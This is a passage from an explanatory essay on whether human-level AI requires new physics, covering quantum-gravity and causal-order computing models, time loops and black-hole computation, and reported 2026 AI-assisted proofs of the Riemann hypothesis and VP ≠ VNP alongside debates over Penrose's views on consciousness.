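His example, which he offers only for discussion, is a group of probes surrounded by photons. Each probe has about the Planck mass, 20 micrograms, which might be light enough for quantum effects and heavy enough for gravitational ones. Four satellites broadcast the times on their clocks, and the four readings a probe receives serve as its position. At each position the probe may emit a flash, and its detector may register a photon. The program is a table of which probes should flash at which positions, and the output is the list of detections. The programmer can't write "flash if the previous probe saw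 a photon", because "previous" may have no meaning. A probe that needs another probe's result has to receive it as a physical signal.

Nobody could design a quantum-gravity computer without a theory of quantum gravity. Without one, an engineer could not be sure that an odd result came from quantum gravity, and would not know how the output depended on the program. String theory and its main rivals do not help much yet, because it is unclear what would count as an input or output in them.

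Hardy thinks a quantum-gravity computer might be very fast. However we ordered its events, some influences would run backwards, so it might in effect have some information about its own future. Simulating it step by step would also require tracking many more probabilities than an ordinary quantum computer requires. He did not prove that it would be faster, which would take a more explicit model. He also thinks a digital computer could probably simulate it, given enough time, by calculating the probabilities and using random bits to choose the outcomes, in which case it could not compute anything non-computable.

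### Two operations in both orders

The simplest explicit model is the quantum switch, one of the main subjects of the survey *A map of indefinite causal order* (Escandón-Monardes, 2025). A qubit called the control determines the order in which a second qubit, the target, goes through two boxes, A and B. The target goes through A first if the control is 0 and through B first if the control is 1. If the control is in a superposition of 0 and 1, the order is also in a superposition.

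Suppose A flips the target between 0 and 1, and B changes the sign of the amplitude of 1. If a target that starts as 0 goes through A first, it becomes 1 and then −1. If it goes through B first, it stays 0 and then becomes 1. The two results differ only by a minus sign. With other pairs of boxes, the order makes no difference.

Now suppose someone has two sealed boxes and knows only that reversing their order either changes nothing or introduces a minus sign. With the switch, they can find out which by using each box once. The control starts as (0 + 1)/√2 and becomes (0 − 1)/√2 only if reversing the order introduces a minus sign. One more gate and a measurement distinguish the two states with certainty, as in Shor's two-qubit example. Chiribella proved in 2012 that a circuit that uses each box once in a fixed order cannot always get the answer right.

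The switch solves a version of this task with n boxes in about n uses of the boxes, compared with about n² for a circuit with a fixed order. *Quantum computation with indefinite causal structures* (Araújo, Allard Guérin and Baumeler, 2017) describes this as the biggest advantage then known. The advantage matters only if the boxes are sealed, because anyone who knows what is inside a box can build a copy. When the boxes are reversible gates, as here, an ordinary quantum computer can reproduce the two-box switch with one extra copy of one of them. The switch therefore gives no comparable advantage on a problem like factoring, where we know the whole program.

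Several laboratories have built quantum switches with light. In the first, built in 2015, a photon's path was the control and its polarisation was the target. More recent experiments have tried to show that the order of events is indefinite. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental violation of a Bell-like inequality for causal order*, used a score that combines two games. In one, two experimenters inside the switch try to pass each other messages, and a distant third experimenter, Bob, has to get a result that matches the message's direction. In the other, Bob's results have to show a strong quantum correlation with those of a fourth experimenter. If every run had a definite order, even a hidden one, Bob could do well in the first game only if his results were predictable from that order, and predictable results do badly in the second. The combined score could then be at most 1.75,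 while an ideal switch scores about 1.85.

Guo and colleagues exceeded the limit of 1.75 by 5.7 standard deviations. *Toward an Experimental Device-Independent Verification of Indefinite Causal Order* (2025) and *Experimental device-independent certification of indefinite causal order* (2025) describe similar tests. The main weakness of the Guo experiment is that each station inside the switch has to stay open long enough to accept the photon whichever way it comes. Signals could in principle pass in both directions during that time, which would also explain the high score. These experiments don't involve gravity, and the photon takes two routes through ordinary spacetime.

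Gravity could produce a switch too. *Quantum Algorithms in a Superposition of Spacetimes* (Shmueli, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which two clocks each trigger an operation on a qubit. Clocks run slower near a heavy object, so an object near one clock makes the other clock's operation happen first. If the object is in a superposition of being near each clock, the order of the operations should also be in superposition. An ordinary quantum computer can efficiently produce the same final state by using a qubit in place of the heavy object. If gravity makes the object's superposition collapse, as Penrose proposes, the operations happen in just one order, chosen at random.

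Shmueli also considered a more speculative case, in which the two orders interfere with each other and the object's position does not record which one happened. Shmueli assumed that this takes more resources the more completely the two results cancel. Such a computer could efficiently determine whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points, a problem experts believe is hard for quantum computers. It could also estimate how far a point is from the nearest point of a many-dimensional grid. Shmueli found no obvious way for it to solve NP-complete problems. There is no experimental evidence that orders can interfere like this.

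### Laboratories with no fixed order between them

Ognyan Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner proposed a more general model, the process matrix. They imagined several closed laboratories where ordinary quantum theory holds inside each one, but nothing fixes the order in which systems travel between them. A process matrix describes how the laboratories are connected. The main requirement is that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1, whatever the experimenters inside do.

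Araújo and colleagues proved an upper limit on what a computer based on process matrices could do efficiently. An ordinary quantum computer can simulate one by running a program many times and keeping only the runs in which certain measurements give the required results. Usually almost every run fails. If failed runs didn't count toward the running time, a quantum computer could efficiently solve the problems in a class called PP, which includes every problem whose solutions are easy to check. PP lies within another class, PSPACE, so a digital computer can solve everything in it given enough time, which means that a computer based on process matrices can't solve the halting problem.

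Araújo and colleagues hoped that process matrices would prove much less powerful than this limit allows. *What Can Be Computed with Indefinite Causal Structure?* (Shmueli, October 2026) showed otherwise, proving that process matrices can efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check.

The proof starts with a puzzle that has exactly one solution, z, among all strings of n bits. It uses an operation that swaps z with the string of n zeros and leaves every other string unchanged. Applying the operation to the zeros would reveal z, but building it directly requires knowing z. A quantum computer can still prepare a superposition that pairs each string with what the operation would turn it into. This is possible because every string except z and the zeros is paired with itself, and the program that checks solutions can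 recognise z.

Measuring this superposition would almost never reveal z, because only two of its 2ⁿ pairs contain the swap. Quantum teleportation can use the superposition to apply the operation to a chosen input, but it works properly only if 2n measured bits all happen to be 0. For a 50-bit puzzle, the chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰.

The process matrix makes this lucky case certain. The program receives a string r from the laboratories, flips each bit of r where the corresponding measured bit is 1, and sends the result back. The laboratories return it unchanged as r, so the string must be the same before and after the flips. This is possible only if all the measured bits are 0. Shmueli proved that this arrangement is a valid process, and used a known method to convert puzzles with many solutions into puzzles with one.

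A process that is valid on paper may not be physically possible. Quantum theory is reversible, apart from measurement, so Araújo and three other physicists proposed that a process is physically possible only if it is part of a larger reversible one. Shmueli's process meets this condition, but the only known efficient way to write down the larger process uses z, the answer to the puzzle.

Shmueli also studied processes that are reversible from the start and that a computer can construct without knowing the answer. These processes can efficiently solve a narrower problem called unique-sink orientation. Every edge of an n-dimensional cube has an arrow along it, and every face, whatever its dimension, has exactly one corner with none of the face's arrows leading away from it. The task is to find that corner for the whole cube. A 50-dimensional cube has about 10¹⁵ corners, and the best known quantum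 methods take exponential time. If no fast quantum method exists, even reversible processes would be more powerful than quantum computers. Nobody knows whether nature allows these processes, and experiments so far have tested only the switch.

### Sending an answer back in time

General relativity has solutions in which a traveller who always moves towards the future ends up in their own past. Gödel found one in 1949. Physicists call the traveller's path a closed timelike curve. It leads to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents their own birth. In computing terms, a bit goes round the loop and comes back flipped, so neither 0 nor 1 is a consistent value for it.

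In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a way out, which was to require only the bit's probabilities, rather than its value, to stay the same around the loop. If the bit is 0 with probability ½ and 1 with probability ½, flipping it leaves those probabilities unchanged. Every loop of limited size has at least one state that stays the same in this sense, and Deutsch supposed that one such state would occur in nature.

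A programmer could exploit this. Suppose one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 solves a puzzle. A machine in the loop receives a number, returns it unchanged if it is the solution, and otherwise returns the next number, going from 3 back to 0. If the solution is 2, the machine turns 0 into 1, 1 into 2, and 3 into 0 but leaves 2 unchanged, so 2 is the only number that can consistently be in the loop. The same method works with 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, and the machine still checks only one.

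Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, proved that with time loops of limited size, digital and quantum computers could both efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. A machine in such a loop could give the answer to a very long computation that needs only modest memory. It receives one stage of the computation and an extra bit. It normally computes the next stage and leaves the bit unchanged, but if it receives the final stage, it returns the first stage and sets the bit to the answer. The only consistent state is an even mixture of all the stages, each paired with the correct answer. Reading the result therefore gives a random stage and the correct answer, although the machine carried out only one step.

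This is far faster than any known computer, but a digital computer could still get the same answers eventually. Loops of unlimited size are different. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, proved that they would solve the halting problem. The loop carries a record of the first steps of the program being tested, and the machine treats it as follows:

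- If the record contains a mistake, the machine replaces it with a record of the first step only.
- If the record shows the program stopping, the machine returns it unchanged.
- Otherwise, the machine tosses a coin. It either adds one more step to the record or goes back to a record of the first step only.

If the program eventually stops, the only consistent record is the complete one. If it runs forever, the loop contains a one-step record with probability ½, a two-step record with probability ¼, and so on, for an average of only two steps. Reading the record once is therefore enough to tell whether the program stops, because a record that doesn't show it stopping can occur only if it never does.

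Aaronson and colleagues also proved that unlimited loops, even with a quantum computer inside, could solve only the halting problem and problems that reduce to it. The extra power depends heavily on the rules. Under another proposed rule, which keeps only the histories where the loop closes, unlimited loops give only computable answers unless the starting probabilities can add up to infinity.

There is no evidence that time loops exist. Creating one seems to require exotic conditions, such as regions with negative energy density, and settling whether it is possible would probably take a theory of quantum gravity. Even if a computer could use a time loop, the result might be a consistent state that the programmer didn't intend, such as one in which the computer never turns on. Charles Bennett and colleagues objected in 2009 that Deutsch's rule conflicts with the ordinary meaning of probability.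 If a coin toss determines the input, the output need not be the corresponding mixture of the outputs for heads and for tails. Aaronson and colleagues answered that almost any model of time loops has this problem. Many physicists would take this problem, along with the enormous computing power that time loops would provide, as a reason to doubt that such loops are possible.

### Watching an endless computation

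General relativity might offer another way to solve the halting problem, without time travel. In a 1992 paper, the philosopher Mark Hogarth asked whether the theory allows an observer to view an eternity in a finite time. It does in what is now called a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. There, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer on another path reaches, in a finite time, a point that can receive signals from the computer's entire history.

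The standard example uses an idealised rotating black hole. A computer stays outside, searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and sends a signal if it finds one. An observer falls in and, before crossing a second horizon inside the black hole, receives everything that the outside universe will ever send. If no signal has come by then, no counterexample exists. The observer could use the same method to find out whether any given program ever stops.

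The observer probably wouldn't survive. Light that enters the black hole over an infinite time reaches the observer within a finite time, so its frequency and energy increase without limit. The light's gravity would probably also destroy the region the observer is trying to enter. Penrose pointed out this instability and proposed the strong cosmic censorship conjecture, which in its usual form would rule out such regions in realistic black holes. The computer would also need unlimited memory and energy, and it would have to run forever without breaking down. A real black hole would eventually evaporate.

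### What wormholes suggest

The best-understood models of quantum gravity are holographic. They describe a universe with a curved shape called anti-de Sitter space. Physicists conjecture that everything in it, including gravity, is equivalent to a gravity-free quantum system on its boundary. A set of rules called the dictionary translates between the two. If a quantum computer can efficiently simulate the boundary, and the dictionary is easy to apply, then gravity adds no computing power in such a universe.

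*Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani, 2019) argues that one of the usual assumptions must be wrong. It considers a wormhole that joins two black holes. The wormhole's volume keeps growing for an exponentially long time, whereas most quantities on the boundary soon settle down. *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science* (Baiguera, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mismatch led physicists to look for something on the boundary that grows for as long as the volume does. Leonard Susskind suggested complexity, the smallest number of gates that could produce the boundary's quantum state.

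Complexity is very hard to measure. Bouland and colleagues imagine repeatedly letting the boundary system scramble itself and then disturbing one random qubit. Someone who doesn't know which disturbances took place can't easily tell whether the process has run for a short or a long time. In a simplified model, distinguishing the result of k disturbances from a completely random state takes about 2^(k/2) uses of the scrambling operation, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 disturbances.

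The volume of the wormhole seems easy to estimate by comparison. Many observers inside could each explore a small part of it. They couldn't meet to share their results, but a quantum computer that simulated them could combine those results. If the dictionary is easy to apply and a quantum computer can efficiently simulate gravity, the computer could translate a boundary state into a wormhole, estimate the volume, and so learn something that was supposed to be too hard to compute. Bouland and colleagues conclude that either the dictionary is exponentially complex, at least for the inside of a wormhole, or quantum gravity can do things that no quantum computer can efficiently simulate.

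Their argument depends on a conjecture that the scrambled states are as hard to tell apart in a black hole as in the simplified model. It also requires observers throughout the wormhole. Yoshida (2020), in *Remarks on Black Hole Complexity Puzzle*, objects that nobody could place these observers correctly without already knowing the wormhole's shape.

In a version by Susskind, a single observer jumps into one of the black holes. The complexity is either rising or falling, depending on whether someone disturbed the other black hole earlier, and it should be hard to tell which from the boundary. But the observer would apparently find out at once from whether a shock wave hits them. Susskind's answer was that the observer can't send the result back out. On this view, the limits of quantum computers apply only to people who stay outside the horizon, and someone inside might learn the answer faster.

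Yoshida thinks there is no shortcut even inside the black hole. In Yoshida's account, an observer who falls in disturbs the black hole and breaks the quantum link between its interior and the other side, so the observer never meets the shock wave. If so, the usual picture of the interior, which leaves out the observer's own gravity, is wrong. An experiment is unlikely to settle this disagreement with Susskind soon, because it concerns what happens inside a black hole. Our universe is also not an anti-de Sitter space.

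### Would any of this help Penrose?

Even if Bouland and colleagues are right and gravity does outperform quantum computers, their argument is only about efficiency. The same is true of the quantum switch, process matrices and time loops of limited size. Any such machine might be enormously fast, but an ordinary computer could still work out the same answers given enough time and memory.

Digital computers might be too slow for human-level AI if human thought depended on such a machine, but people show no sign of having this kind of speed. Finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, since a computer can check a proof quickly. Shmueli's process-matrix computer could therefore find any formal proof of reasonable length almost as easily as it could check one, while mathematicians have spent centuries looking for some proofs. Aaronson notes that there is little evidence of brains efficiently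 solving the hardest problems in NP, let alone non-computable problems.

Computers that used unlimited time loops or Malament–Hogarth spacetimes could solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can do, but that ability alone would not make them intelligent. Such a device could settle Goldbach's conjecture. It wouldn't explain the answer, choose an interesting question or write a letter. A human-level AI might use the device as a tool, much as people use calculators.

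None of these models contains the physics Penrose has in mind. Most of them keep quantum theory as it is and make cause and effect, or spacetime, more flexible. Penrose proposes that gravity collapses superpositions, which would change quantum theory and could prevent Hardy's machine from working. By his formula, a water droplet of the Planck mass, about a third of a millimetre wide, would stay in a superposition of two separate places for about half a trillionth of a second.

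Hardy suggests that his work may support Penrose "in spirit if not in detail", because a quantum-gravity computer might reach its answers in a way quite unlike any digital simulation of it. That difference could matter to someone who thinks understanding depends on how a machine works inside. However, it doesn't provide the non-computable step that Penrose's argument needs. Unlimited time loops would provide one, but Penrose's argument also covers oracle machines, so by his reasoning even a computer with such a loop would lack human understanding.

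## Have digital computers already done what was said to need other physics?

If human understanding depends on physics that no existing machine uses, the AI systems of 2026 lack that understanding, and there should be intellectual work they cannot do as a result. Penrose has looked for such work in mathematics and chess.

### What Penrose expected

Many scientists think computers may soon exceed any human's mental abilities. Penrose (2019) disagreed in *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, using examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is "essentially distinct from computation". An older profile in Times Higher Education gives a stronger version of his position, that people appreciate mathematical truths through understanding, which depends on consciousness and which no computer can imitate. If so, computers should fail to produce the results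 that understanding produces. Aaronson noted in 2016 that, ironically, AI research could go ahead at full speed on a view like Penrose's, because there would be little danger of machines overtaking us.

Penrose's more recent remarks are mostly about consciousness. In an interview that TubeGraph summarises, he calls "artificial intelligence" a misnomer, since intelligence requires consciousness, and suggests "artificial cleverness" instead. He compares current AI to mathematics students who cleverly repeat what they have learned without understanding it. *Un article de Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes him as saying that Gödel's theorem destroys the most important myth about AI, and that AI will never be conscious. In these remarks he doesn't name a task at which AI will fail, though he did with his chess position.

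### The chess position

In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position meant to defeat computers but not people. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. White is to move and must find a draw. The Telegraph (2017) printed the institute's invitation to solve it, which was open "even" to quantum computers.

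James Tagg, who led the institute, said the puzzle required "far too many" calculations for existing supercomputers, according to Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020). Penrose said a chess computer would assume a win for Black because of the number of pieces, while a person would quickly see otherwise. He was right about at least one leading program of the time. *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* reports that Stockfish 8 still scored the position at −28 after five minutes, roughly a 28-pawn lead for Black.

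The position is a draw because Black can move only its bishops. Its king, queen and rooks are trapped behind its own pawns, which are blocked too. All three bishops are on dark squares, so White's king can keep moving on the light squares for ever without being in check. White only has to avoid taking either of the rooks that its pawns attack, since that would let Black's other pieces out. After fifty moves each without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

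A computer can easily confirm this. The three bishops can occupy 26 dark squares, which gives 2,600 ways to place them, and White's king can occupy at most 25 light squares, so there are at most 65,000 arrangements. A program that records the positions it has examined could check them all in about a second on a laptop.

Stockfish had trouble because its programmers designed it to win ordinary games, where counting pieces and looking many moves ahead works well. In *Penrose Puzzle*, on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, H. G. Muller thought that even an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist circuit board with a tiny processor, could probably solve the puzzle with the right program. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) called the logic behind the experiment "not compelling".

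Penrose could still answer that a programmer who tells the computer to look for blocked positions has supplied the insight. A better test would be a problem where nobody knows the right idea in advance.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 in this example. Riemann stated the hypothesis differently, as the claim that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with a real part of ½.

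Mathematicians had said beforehand that a proof would need new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao of UCLA as saying in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October he guessed that a proof might come in 2050.

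On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the statement and the proof as correct the next day, using several independent checking programs.

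*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes much of Alpöge's unusually detailed account of who did what. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

He gives one step as an example. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, as x² does at 0. Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude proposed getting a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to X, the chain would have about √X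 links. Alpöge expected this to make his colleagues "fall out of their chairs".

Most people would call that step an insight if a graduate student had suggested it. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral source on how much of the work Claude did, but that doesn't affect the proof's correctness.

Alpöge is also a number theorist, and he pointed Claude in the right direction, so a follower of Penrose could say that the understanding in this collaboration came from him.

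### VP ≠ VNP

That reply is harder to make about a result that Anthropic released three days later. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the paper is about 70 pages long, comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, and lists Claude as its only author. It proves VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about which formulas a computer can work out efficiently. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that OpenAI released a different proof about six hours later.

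The conjecture is about two ways of getting a single number from a square table of numbers. If the rows of the table are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a combination of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A computer can get the determinant without calculating all those products. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so the computer can turn almost half the table into zeros and finish after a few thousand multiplications. This method doesn't work for the permanent. According to the new theorem, no other method will work well either, because the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

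Proving this means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists had been trying to do so since 1979. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented and said it seemed to pack decades of mathematical work into a few days, according to РБК-Україна.

People still chose the problem, built the models and trained them on a huge amount of human mathematics. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, and their teachers often suggest what to work on. If understanding learned from people is enough to settle questions those people could not, a digital computer can do the work without new physics.

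One of nine more papers that OpenAI published the following day bears on the claim that digital computers are too slow. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 2.25. For n = 10,000, the powers of n alone would give a thousandfold saving. The real saving at this size might be much smaller, or zero, because the formula leaves out how much work each step involves. Still, a digital machine found a theoretically faster way to do the main calculation in digital AI.

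These are some of the best known of hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The methods were not always new. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had "toyed with" but might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

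### Does this refute the argument from Gödel?

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute the claim that people can in principle go beyond any formal system. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed axioms and rules, so Lean with its axioms is a formal system in Gödel's sense. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems in Alpöge's files rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Penrose's argument concerns truths that such a system cannot prove, and the Riemann hypothesis is not one of them. A program that listed all possible proofs, shortest first, would eventually have found a proof of it.

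Like the human mathematicians Feferman described, Claude cannot have found the proof by listing every possible one. If each of the 17 million lines had involved just one choice between two options, there would be 2¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with more than five million digits, and no computer could list that many in practice.

The proofs count against the prediction that machines without special physics cannot do leading mathematical research. If such research depended on the general understanding that Penrose thinks no program can have, we would expect computers to get stuck well before the hardest open problems, but by the end of November 2026 they had solved several of them. So either this kind of research does not need that understanding, or the understanding is computable. Neither possibility is a reason to think that human-level AI needs new physics.

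A defender of Penrose could limit the argument to deciding which axioms to trust, the one activity that Gödel's theorem directly concerns. In Lean, for example, two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. But by Gödel's second theorem, if Lean's axioms are consistent, nobody can prove their consistency from those axioms alone. People eventually have to trust either those axioms or stronger ones.

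Aaronson would bet his left leg that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too. But he has no idea whether they stay consistent when someone adds a certain very strong axiom about infinite sets. He says he makes these judgments by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from using the same fallible process.

### Can a machine succeed without understanding?

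No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad, who supervised the person behind a rival proof attempt made without AI, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

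Many mathematicians want a proof to impart understanding as well as certainty, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of the field's values, says that it should. One could therefore argue that Claude produced a correct string of symbols and that understanding will come only when people have worked through it.

Penrose's comparison with students who repeat their lessons doesn't fit this case well, because there was no finished proof to repeat. But there might be other ways to succeed without understanding. To find out, we need to say what understanding lets someone do that merely having the right answer doesn't.

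In the chess puzzle, for example, a person who understands the draw can say what would spoil it. If one of Black's bishops were on a light square, it could check the king and attack White's pawns, so the argument for a draw would fail. We could give a program hundreds of altered positions, some drawn and some lost, and ask it to explain the difference.

We could ask an AI to shorten the Riemann proof, identify its key steps, and list other problems the same idea would solve. Alpöge expects the argument "will be massively simplified". The most convincing test would be to have the AI teach the proof to number theorists and see whether they could then prove things they couldn't before.

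There is already a little evidence of this kind. Root.cz reports that several of the November computer science results came from one framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. Reusing one idea on several problems is a fairly good sign of understanding. In August, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a weaker result in the attempt, and it recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

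Its judgement is not always so good. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, a forecaster asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days. It answered 0.05 per cent and said anything above 0.5 per cent would be "badly miscalibrated". Among other mistakes, it had not considered that the forecaster might be asking because a proof had already appeared. Human forecasters hadn't done well either. A week before the announcement, they expected a proof in 2035, according to thezvi.

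AI may also be much better at mathematics than at other things. Understanding AI suggests that we could get models that solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Human-level AI, as defined here, must also do that sort of work, so the mathematical results do not show that it exists yet.

One likely reason for the difference is feedback. A model can improve by using Lean to get a definite answer about whether a proof is correct, but nothing comparable exists for weddings. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Models would then still be weak at everything else, and fixing that might take years.

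But this weakness doesn't support Penrose's theory. He chose mathematics as the clearest case of human thought going beyond computation, and no one has argued that everyday planning requires more non-computable insight than number theory does. Digital computers have made some of their greatest progress in mathematics.

### Does intelligence require consciousness?

Penrose's reasoning about intelligence goes roughly like this:

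1. Intelligence requires understanding.
2. Understanding requires awareness.
3. No computation can produce awareness.
4. So no computer can be intelligent.

The conclusion follows, but its meaning depends on the definition of "intelligence". If the definition includes awareness, a computer could do all the intellectual work that people do and still not count as intelligent. It would be human-level AI in the sense used here, and Penrose would call it extremely clever. To show that such a machine is impossible, he also needs the claim that some intellectual work requires awareness, which the argument from Gödel was supposed to establish.

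In people, awareness and ability go together. For example, nobody proves theorems under a general anaesthetic. But this doesn't show that computers need awareness to prove theorems, just as people's need to breathe doesn't show that computers need lungs.

Several recent critics of digital consciousness separate the question of whether computers can be conscious from the question of whether they can be intelligent. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 that no computer will ever be conscious. In his view, a computation is only a description that an experiencing person imposes on a physical process by deciding which voltages count as which symbols. He uses the term "abstraction fallacy" for mistaking the description for the thing itself. For example, a graphics chip could simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. Yet he does not rule out AGI.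 According to InfoCom's *Η Google DeepMind απορρίπτει την πιθανότητα συνείδησης στην ΤΝ* (2026), he sees such systems as sophisticated tools that get better at complex tasks without feeling anything.

In the photosynthesis example, the simulation makes no glucose because glucose is a substance. A proof is a pattern of symbols, so a computer that perfectly simulated a mathematician writing out a proof would produce a real proof. The same is true of a translation, a legal argument or a chess move. Most of what we ask of human-level AI is of this kind, though Lerchner may be right that consciousness is more like glucose and can't be produced by simulating it.

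Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, point out that philosophers have made arguments like Lerchner's for decades. They reject the computational theory of mind entirely and think that consciousness depends on how living things organise and maintain themselves, though they leave open whether we could build an artificial system that does this. They also endorse Searle's point that a robot could behave just like a real agent without understanding anything, so they accept that performance does not settle whether a machine understands.

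Seth thinks consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, but he expects AI systems will "surely get smarter still".

Bishop and Nasuto list Penrose among those who think that consciousness has causal power, meaning it affects what we do. That may be true, but even if awareness helps a mathematician notice a promising idea, a computer might find the same idea another way, such as by trying many unpromising ones first.

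### Would quantum consciousness mean that AI needs quantum hardware?

Suppose that experiments one day establish that people are conscious only while certain molecules in their neurons are entangled. This would be one of the great discoveries in biology. To conclude from it that human-level AI needs quantum hardware, we would also have to know that:

- consciousness contributes something to our intellectual work;
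- a machine could not get the same benefit in some other way;
- a digital computer could not calculate that contribution at a bearable cost.

Experiments with anaesthetics and microtubules don't address any of these. Neven's theory of consciousness, for example, needs only ordinary quantum theory, so a digital computer could still simulate the brain, given enough time. If the quantum states had little effect on the signals neurons send one another, the computer wouldn't need to simulate those states in detail.

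Campero and colleagues similarly sort objections to digital consciousness by level. Some objections concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs. Others concern the steps it uses to produce those outputs, or what it is physically made of. They place the claim that consciousness requires a non-computable ability at the input-output level, and the claim that it requires quantum properties at the physical level. Penrose believes both claims. Finding quantum states in neurons would support the physical claim, but the claim about a non-computable ability would still need separate evidence.

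Chalmers doubts that Penrose's physics explains experience, but allows that it might conceivably help explain human behaviour if that behaviour turned out to be non-computable. We would first need to find an example of non-computable human behaviour.

Aaronson has discussed a quite different way quantum physics could matter for consciousness. Perhaps only things that can't be copied are conscious. A computer program can be copied, rerun from the same starting point, or moved to another machine. Nobody can do this with a brain, and if the relevant details of a brain are quantum states, nobody ever will, because unknown quantum states can't be copied. Aaronson presents this as a possibility worth considering, and he doesn't think it would let the brain compute anything a Turing machine can't. If it is right, a digital computer could match us at every intellectual task and still lack consciousness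 simply because we could back it up.
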